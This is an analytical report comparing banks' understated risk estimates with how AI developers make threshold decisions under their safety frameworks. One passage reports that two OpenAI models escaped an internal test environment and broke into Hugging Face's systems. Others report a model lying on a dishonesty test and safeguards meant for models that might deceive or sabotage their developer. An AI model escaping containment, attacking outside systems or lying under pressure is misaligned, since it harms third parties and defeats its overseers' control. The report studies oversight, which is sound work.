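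For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they affected required capital. At the median estimate, this difference lowers required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. In every year from 2008 to 2012, model-based loans defaulted more often than banks had estimated, while the same banks' estimates for standard loans were about right or slightly too high. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the model-based loans, an increase of 76%.

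The financial crisis alone can't explain these errors, since they continued through the recovery and did not affect the standard loans. The banks also seem to have known that the model-based loans were risky, because they charged an average of 8.8% interest on them, compared with 7.9% on standard loans. The researchers inferred these rates from loan balances and companies' interest payments, and the inferred rates closely matched the true rates where both were available.

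Banks do not seem to have simply lowered the numbers by hand, because an existing loan's default estimate did not change significantly when the loan moved to the model-based approach. The errors were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, a loan officer who has doubts about a borrower has less reason to record them when doing so raises the bank's capital requirement. A bank may also end up lending more to companies that its model rates too favourably. AI developers' assessments could become less reliable in a similar way, without anyone falsifying a result, if developers kept only the tests that their models pass.

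### Understated trading risk when capital is short

Banks also estimate the risk of the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. The usual measure, value-at-risk, is a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A bank that takes more risk should report a larger figure, but its losses should not exceed that figure more often. Outsiders can therefore test a bank's honesty or skill by counting breaches, the days on which its losses exceed the figure.

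*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted breaches at 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013. Accurate models would produce 0.63 breaches a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but only 0.09 before 2007 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. This link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed reliable figures.

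Regulators do penalise banks for repeated breaches, but the penalty is mild. Suppose that a bank's true value-at-risk is $100 million. Regulators multiply this by the square root of ten, to cover ten days of trading, and then by three, so the bank needs $949 million of capital. If it reports $80 million instead, it needs only $759 million. With normally distributed losses, it will have about eight breaches a year instead of two or three. Under the Basel rules, eight breaches raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.75, and the requirement becomes

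$80 million × √10 × 3.75 = $949 million,

the same as if the bank had reported accurately from the start. The higher multiplier ends the bank's advantage without charging it for the months in which it needed less capital, although supervisors also watch the bank more closely. *Banks Next Top Model* describes this choice as a trade-off between lower capital requirements now and penalties later if regulators detect the misreporting. A bank that is short of capital may gladly accept the delay, because raising money could be cheaper by then.

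Banks with up to four breaches in the past year are in a green zone, and those with five to nine are in a yellow zone. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank's incentives change suddenly between four and five breaches, while the quality of its model should not. A green-zone bank wants to avoid the burdens of closer supervision, but a yellow-zone bank already has many of them. The study covered only 16 banks, so there were probably few cases near the threshold, and the size of the jump is uncertain.

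### Different banks, same loan

When several banks jointly fund a large loan, known as a syndicated loan, American supervisors collect default estimates from more than one of them. Plosser and Santos (2018) used these data in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. The pattern was stronger for large loans, risky borrowers and borrowers that outsiders know little about.

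The 2014 version of the study covers 15 banks. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's averaged 69% above it. On average, a capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a default estimate 0.07 percentage points lower. Plosser and Santos did not check the estimates against later defaults, so these comparisons do not show which banks were right.

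The same bank tended to report lower risk estimates, relative to other banks, when its own capital was lower. A permanent difference in optimism or comfort with risk between low-capital banks and others can't explain this. The estimates of low-capital banks also explained less of the interest they charged, so these banks apparently set prices using information that they left out of their reports to regulators.

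### The output floor

Supervisors had approved the German banks' models in advance and required the banks to validate them every year, yet the estimates were too low. The third Basel agreement, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, still lets banks use their own models but limits how much the models can reduce their capital requirements. In December 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with standard weights, and the figure it uses can't be less than 72.5% of the standard one.

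Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are $100 billion under the standard weights and $60 billion under its own models. The floor raises the second figure to $72.5 billion, and at 8% the bank's minimum capital rises from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion. The bank gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. But if its models gave $85 billion, it could still lower that figure by $12.5 billion before reaching the floor. The floor also penalises a bank whose loans really are very safe.

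The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in January 2025 and is due to raise it to 72.5% in 2030. British regulators chose to start in January 2027. Behn and colleagues support limits on banks' discretion, but in a research brief for the Cato Institute they criticised the third agreement for adding complexity while still relying on models. They favour simpler, more transparent rules.

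### Errors that later events reveal

Goodwill values, default probabilities and threshold determinations are all estimates that outsiders can hardly verify when a company makes them, and an unfavourable estimate costs the company money in each case. A goodwill write-down can start near zero, and a bank's capital requirement rises gradually with its default estimates, but an AI developer may face most of the cost of safeguards as soon as it decides that a model has crossed a threshold. The developer may therefore be most tempted to shade its judgment in close cases.

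AI thresholds mostly lack later outcomes that would reveal a wrong estimate, because serious misuse of AI is rare. Banks and companies do have such outcomes, since borrowers default, trading losses appear within days, and a disappointing acquisition eventually lowers profits. Suppose that a developer wrongly decides that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and that the mistake creates a 1% chance of an attack each year. There is about a 90% chance that no attack occurs in ten years, in which case the developer's record looks the same as if it had been right. A bank's value-at-risk also concerns a 1% chance, but the bank faces it every trading day, so researchers can count breaches within a year.

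A mistaken judgment about a model's hacking ability would probably come to light sooner than one about biological weapons, because attackers probe software constantly. Researchers can also retest an old model with better tools, if it is still available, and discover an ability that the developer missed. One such discovery would not show whether the developer had been biased or unlucky. Researchers would need many determinations to see whether the errors consistently favoured the developer, as Behn and colleagues could with tens of thousands of loans.

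## What the research predicts for AI developers, and how their decisions compare

Managers and bankers shade their self-assessments most when the evidence is ambiguous and an unfavourable answer is expensive. If AI developers behave in the same way, their threshold determinations should follow five patterns, each under certain conditions:

- Close calls end up below the threshold. This should happen more often when crossing is expensive and when the developer has to act only on proof.
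- Developers reread or rewrite a definition as their models approach it. They can do this if they control the text and nobody has yet had to apply the disputed words.
- Unfavourable findings come late, or soon after a rival's. Delay is easiest when outsiders can't tell whether the developer has finished testing, and a rival's announcement makes the same news less embarrassing.
- Developers withhold evidence that would help their competitors. They should withhold more when competition is intense, and less when they need the trust of investors or governments.
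- Developers declare a crossing early when their safeguards are ready or when the rating advertises the model.

Two developers with the same test score can therefore make opposite decisions. If safeguards cost $10 million to build and the resulting one-month delay to a release costs another $20 million, a developer that has built nothing loses $30 million by declaring that its model has crossed the threshold. A developer that has already built the safeguards loses almost nothing, and it gains if the rating attracts $5 million of business from security firms. An observer needs to know how far along a company's safeguards were before crediting it with candour.

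### How AI developers differ from listed companies

The studies of accounting errors and bank loans drew on thousands of cases. About a dozen AI developers have published frameworks, and outsiders have disputed only a few of their determinations.

AI developers also have no equivalent of a restatement. They do correct published numbers. OpenAI revised some of Astra's medical test scores 19 days after publishing them, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But a developer rarely has a reason to reopen an old rating, because by then it has usually released a stronger model.

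The harm from a wrong rating falls mostly on outsiders. In the disclosure models, firms disclose because investors mark down the shares of those that stay silent. People who might die in a biological attack can't penalize a silent developer this way, and most customers want a capable model with few restrictions. Silence should therefore be more common among AI developers than among listed companies, unless governments or the developers' own staff press them to disclose.

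Finally, there is no settled way to measure dangerous capabilities. Net income is calculated in much the same way every year, but capability tests become less useful as models improve. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the tests it had used for its High cybersecurity threshold, because new models scored too close to the maximum. Scoring rules also affect whether a model crosses a threshold. On a set of 60 questions about the practical difficulties of making biological weapons, Astra answered 63% correctly and refused many of the rest. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating a model. This raised Astra's score to 90%, above the indicative threshold of 80%. Counting refusals this way favours the verdict that is more burdensome for the developer, which is the opposite of what the bank research would predict.

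### The biology designations of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards its framework then required for models past its threshold for biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models were past the threshold but could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not found that the model was past it. In one of its trials, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored 25% on average with only the internet and 63% with the model's help. A developer determined to classify its model as below the threshold could have objected that writing a plan is much easier than acquiring a weapon.

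Anthropic chose the more burdensome option in this borderline case, which contradicts the simplest prediction. But the conditions for an early declaration were also present. Anthropic had the safeguards ready on the day of release, and they blocked such a narrow range of requests that most customers would hardly notice them. Eight days before the release, the company had also made the matching security standard easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with wide access who sets out to steal the model.

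OpenAI followed in July by treating ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biology and chemistry. It too lacked definitive evidence and called the decision a precaution. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level, which is below a critical capability level, for the same kinds of weapons.

Three companies reached similar conclusions within about ten weeks, much as earnings warnings cluster within an industry. The companies may have copied one another, but they were also releasing models of similar strength at about the same time. OpenAI probably didn't wait for Anthropic before starting work, since it outlined its preparations for the High threshold in June, before its own declaration.

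The precaution then lasted more than a year. In September 2026, OpenAI still rated Astra High "precautionarily". Astra had passed the indicative threshold on three of the four relevant tests, but OpenAI was considering retiring two of those three because they may have become too easy for models. On the fourth, which involves finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, Astra scored 45%, below the 54% threshold, even with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI also said that laboratory studies might still change its conclusion. OpenAI could have used this evidence to argue for a lower rating, but it did not.

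OpenAI also replaced most of its tests for the Critical level in biology. This could have hidden a bad result but did not, since Astra scored 0% and 11% on the two retired tests, far below their thresholds of 30% and 90%. Astra came closer on the test that OpenAI kept, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60, and it scored below the thresholds on all three new tests. OpenAI set the new thresholds itself and calls them preliminary. It chose them after internal discussion and, for the new tests, a survey of 14 outside experts.

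### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, announced the company's first High rating for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI again said that it applied the rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

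OpenAI used three tests: professional hacking puzzles, a set of vulnerable web applications called CVE-Bench, and the Cyber Range, in which a model attacks a simulated network. It treated passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it judged that the model did not operate consistently enough. The two models did equally well on the puzzles. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to test consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. The gap was clearer on the Cyber Range, where the older model solved 8 of 15 scenarios and the newer one solved 12.

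Four of those 15 scenarios were new. On the other 11, GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten, and the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine. Keeping GPT-5.2-Codex below High may therefore have been a close call in which OpenAI settled on the less burdensome rating, or an accurate assessment of a weaker model. The later decision to rate GPT-5.3-Codex High is easier to interpret, because OpenAI could have cited outside test results to justify a lower rating. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios and did worse than GPT-5.2 Thinking on two of three other kinds of challenge.

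A dispute followed over what the rating required. When OpenAI uses a High model widely in its own operations, its framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceives the company or sabotages its work. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the necessary autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

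Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards its framework required. The group said this broke SB 53, the California law under which large developers can be fined for violating their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that neither its substitute tests nor its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

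OpenAI may well have intended this reading from the start, since a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less able to sabotage its developer. But the clarification first appeared in the same document as the rating that made it relevant, and it reduced what OpenAI had to do. This is the clearest case so far of a developer reinterpreting a definition as a model reaches it. It also shows that a company can readily give a model a high rating but interpret the resulting requirements narrowly, so counting high ratings alone would miss part of the company's discretion.

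### The July incident and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a newly released model that OpenAI rated High. The other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released or named.

OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or one that can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given a general goal. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 25 July 2026) quoted several specialists who thought the incident met this description. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this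 was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer that question and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading put the models over the threshold. He said the best counterargument was that the flaws the models exploited might not count as "all severity levels", and that a more serious demonstration, such as taking control of an operating system's core, might be necessary. He added that models able to work alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI now needed the misalignment safeguards under its own reading from February.

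On 7 August, OpenAI confirmed that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. Later results from a test of breaking out of restricted software environments give that rating some support, since Sol succeeded against one of 22 targets and Astra against ten. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the unnamed model. OpenAI published no rating for it, so outsiders can't tell whether the company judged it to be below Critical or never had to decide. They could ask only after an incident, just as the cyberattacks that companies did not disclose became public only when outsiders exposed them.

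### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI moved much faster with Astra, which was not involved in the incident. After a few days of tests, its experts concluded on 6 August that they could not rule out the Critical level, and the company announced this the next day. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Its largest planned training run was already on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. The company had not yet released Astra and could have kept its doubts private for weeks, so this case contradicts the prediction that companies disclose unfavourable findings late.

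On 1 September, OpenAI declared that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Part of the evidence was Astra's 100% score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did much better than Sol.

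Expert-supervised trials were more persuasive. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but suggested no ideas. Within 29 hours the model had broken out of a widely used browser, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, which is the kind of demonstration Johnston had said might be necessary.

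A reluctant developer could reasonably have stayed at High, the less burdensome classification, but OpenAI did not. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the main trials covered a browser and an operating system. Irregular, an outside tester, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

By then, however, OpenAI had already done the expensive work, having spent August strengthening its safeguards. In the post that declared the crossing, it also declared those safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) mentions the Critical rating alongside OpenAI's claim to have opened a new era, and the first users included selected organisations in OpenAI's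 Daybreak programme for cyber defence. A Critical rating also makes the model more attractive to those customers.

Advertising is probably a weaker explanation for the announcement of 7 August. OpenAI had just admitted that its models had attacked another company. It needed to regain the trust of governments and the public, which gave it good reason to report the next problem early. Any of these motives could have produced the same statements, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which one did.

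### High for AI self-improvement

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement corresponds to the performance of a good mid-career research engineer. In September, Astra stayed below it, solving 78% of 41 tasks based on real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reported that this score was below its indicative threshold. OpenAI had also replaced two older tests in this area, one because models were scoring close to the maximum and the other because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions.

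Eleven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accompanied a new version of Astra. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement, dropping the "cannot rule out" wording of its earlier ratings. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet the threshold, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported. Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI companies, praised OpenAI for admitting that Astra had crossed the threshold, but doubted that its safeguards would be enough when they mattered most.

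OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra came a week after Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. That timing fits the prediction, although OpenAI had probably been testing the model for longer than a week. OpenAI also called the model the first of its kind that it was deploying "externally", which leaves open whether a model used only inside the company had met the threshold earlier. Outsiders therefore can't measure the delay.

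### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers have mostly reported that their models are below the level that triggers the heaviest duties. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical capability level, although it had reached the warning level for cyberattacks. The model solved almost all of an older set of hard hacking challenges but none of a newer set from start to finish. Relying on the newer set is reasonable if the old one has become too easy, but a developer that wanted to delay reporting that a model had reached a critical level would do the same. Outsiders would have to judge how hard the new challenges are to tell which explanation is better.

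Meta reported in April 2026 that its model Muse Spark was within safe margins for every severe risk it measured, given how the company was deploying the model. That assessment covers the model together with its safeguards, so readers can infer little from it about whether the model's abilities alone were close to a threshold.

xAI's 2025 framework included a limit on behaviour. Its models were to lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In November 2025, xAI reported a rate of 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, compared with 43% for Grok 4. The new model was less honest than its predecessor and stayed within the limit by a single point. One such score could easily be chance, but several in a row would be suspicious.

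### The cases side by side

| Determination | Who raised it first | Time lag | Prediction it fits or contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, precautionary for biology, May 2025 | Anthropic | None; declared at release | Contradicts low close calls; fits early declaration |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent, precautionary High for biology, July 2025 | OpenAI | Eight weeks after Anthropic | Contradicts low close calls; fits following a rival |
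| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro, below critical levels, November 2025 | Google DeepMind | None; reported at release | Could fit low close calls |
| xAI: Grok 4.1, within limit on lying, November 2025 | xAI | None; reported at release | Could fit low close calls |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.2-Codex, below High for cybersecurity, December 2025 | OpenAI | Successor rated High seven weeks later | Could fit low close calls |
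| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex, precautionary High for cybersecurity, February 2026 | OpenAI | None; declared at release | Contradicts low close calls |
| OpenAI: no misalignment safeguards required for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI, then the Midas Project | Press reported the objection after five days | Fits rereading of definitions |
| Meta: Muse Spark, within safe margins, April 2026 | Meta | None; reported at release | Too little detail to tell |
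| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, High and not Critical, summer 2026 | Outside experts questioned it | OpenAI restated the rating 13 days after press report | Could fit low close calls |
| OpenAI: unnamed model in July incident, no public rating | Outside experts | No public determination | Could fit late or withheld findings |
| OpenAI: Astra, Critical for cybersecurity, September 2026 | OpenAI | One day to announce the possibility, 25 more to confirm it | Contradicts low close calls and lateness; fits early declaration |
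| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement, November 2026 | OpenAI | 11 weeks after a lower rating; one week after Anthropic | Contradicts concealment; fits following a rival |

Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly declared that their models had crossed thresholds, even though no outsider had forced them to and the evidence would have supported a lower rating. The table therefore counts against the simple account that developers hide dangerous capabilities whenever they can. A better account has to include how much a declaration would hurt the developer. The companies made most of these declarations when their safeguards were ready, and customers could also see from the cybersecurity ratings that the models were capable.

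The prediction about competitively sensitive evidence is harder to check against these cases. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into and parts of its reports on safeguards, saying that publishing them would help attackers. That is a good reason, but a company protecting a commercial secret could also give it. Anthropic's redactions about automated research are a better test, because Anthropic's stated concern is about competitors.

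A dozen cases are too few to measure how often developers bias their judgments in their own favor. If developers wrongly put one close call in five below the threshold, there would still be about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of finding no such error in eight close calls, so a record of eight without an error would be weak evidence of honesty. The cases are also a biased sample, because declared crossings make news and quiet decisions that a model is below a threshold rarely do. To estimate a rate, researchers would need the scores and internal arguments behind the unannounced decisions.

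## Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold in 2026

Outsiders can rarely compare what a developer publishes about a threshold with what its staff wrote in private. In 2026, Anthropic made a partial comparison possible for one determination by letting METR read the private version of a risk report and publish an opinion of it. The report partly addressed whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross the company's threshold for automated research. In August, Anthropic's public position was that it had not crossed the threshold. On 10 November, the company announced in a document for prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold.

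### Two years of progress in one

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company can meet this threshold in either of two ways. It could have models able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or it could see a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

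- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
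- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, which a company that has doubled its rate achieves in about one year. Researchers who work twice as fast will not necessarily double the rate of progress, because they may still have to wait for models to finish training.

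The burden of proof differs between parts of the threshold. AI's role in the doubling only has to be plausible. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling itself, but the policy does not specify how confident the company must be or how soon the expected doubling must arrive. A company that is 60% sure of a doubling within two years could defend concluding either that it has met the threshold or that it has not.

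### Earlier versions of the threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, covering systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this into two levels. The lower was the ability to fully automate entry-level research, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined gain from computing power and better algorithms. Under the precautionary standard at the time, Anthropic could keep its existing safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

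Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and adjusted this threshold again in April, calling the changes mostly clarifications. In the July revision, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept AI progress at its old rate, even if progress would have slowed to half that rate without them, meaning that the tools had doubled it. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might simply continue in such a case, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement.

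This is a sensible reason, but the change made the threshold harder to meet and took effect on 8 July, one week before the cutoff date for the next risk report. This fits the prediction that developers rewrite definitions as their models come close to meeting them. Anthropic published the change and its reason, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It is unclear whether the previous wording would have led to a different verdict in August.

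### The February report on Claude Opus 4.6

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey. If nine out of ten people say no and the tenth doesn't reply, nobody has said yes, but it is wrong to report that all ten said no.

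METR's broader objection was that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only the report to rely on. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR also published an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to cover corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

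The February verdict was therefore probably right, although Anthropic had not shown that it was. If Anthropic had still been required to demonstrate a safe distance from the threshold, as in 2025, it would have needed a better argument.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This 30-day gap was the longest the policy allowed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observed that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before. Its models scored too close to the maximum on the best task-based tests for the results to be informative.

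Anthropic therefore had to rely more on signs of how fast its research was moving. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the public report's statement that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend since then.

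The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added, however, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

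At 1.97 times the baseline rate, two years of progress takes one year and six days, and no measurement of research progress is precise enough to distinguish that from one year. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 times the baseline rate as easily as 1.97.

Outsiders did not learn this for another twelve weeks. In September, as part of an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks and ten business days of access to the model to examine whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. METR did not aim to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

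METR gave its opinion of the August report on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. As Zinner notes, METR added that most of the relevant researchers, both its own and Anthropic's, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. These statements are compatible, since someone who thinks there is a 35% chance of a crossing can call it plausible but still think it unlikely.

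### METR's own estimate for October

On the same day, METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which contains an estimate of 1.9. METR calculated this figure from benchmark scores, and it describes progress since October 2025. It is separate from the 1.97 figure, which comes from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and describes the situation in July.

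METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

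This estimate supports opposite verdicts, depending on how sure a company has to be:

| Standard | What it requires | METR's figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to have crossed | Low end of the interval is at least 2 | 1.5 | Not crossed |
| More likely than not | Central estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | Not crossed, narrowly |
| Cannot be ruled out | High end of the interval is at least 2 | 2.8 | Treat as crossed |

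If 1.9 is the median estimate and the interval describes the uncertainty around it, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. A company could then report that it is below the threshold if it waits until a crossing is more likely than not, but it would have to declare a crossing if it acts on a 10% chance.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before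 late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper.

Taking the other evidence into account, most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

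The 80% figure matters because the policy also requires double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. At 1.9 times the old rate, the extra progress is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that, other factors account for 0.18, so research without AI would now be moving at 1.18 times the old rate. AI would then be multiplying the rate by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, well short of 2. With the same 80% share, the overall rate would have to be about 2.7 times the old one to meet this requirement. Under a strict reading of the policy, METR's figures therefore make a crossing look less likely than the headline of "about twice as fast" suggests.

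Experts who saw METR's findings still disagreed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the investigation. She read the report and the policy to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She was judging the situation in October, so her view does not contradict her colleagues' opinion about July.

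### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

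Zinner says the missing material includes forecasts of how future models would perform, and Mowshowitz says it includes an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow research down. Both are directly relevant to the threshold because the forecasts are evidence of whether Anthropic expected a doubling, and the bottlenecks affect whether the trend would lead to further acceleration.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR did not endorse this reasoning, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

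Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A method that doubles the pace of research would be among the most valuable secrets an AI company could have, and publishing it might also speed up the race that worries safety researchers. But the same redactions would also hide any evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold earlier than it admitted. METR had seen the full evidence and found much of it open to several interpretations, so the redacted parts probably do not contain a clear answer.

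### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. An American company doing this files an S-1, a registration statement that includes a list of risks for investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, lists the risk that its models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, as Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reported.

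Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noticed new language about the threshold. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 10 November. The wording changed as follows:

| Filing | Meeting the threshold | Noticing an acceleration in time |
|---|---|---|
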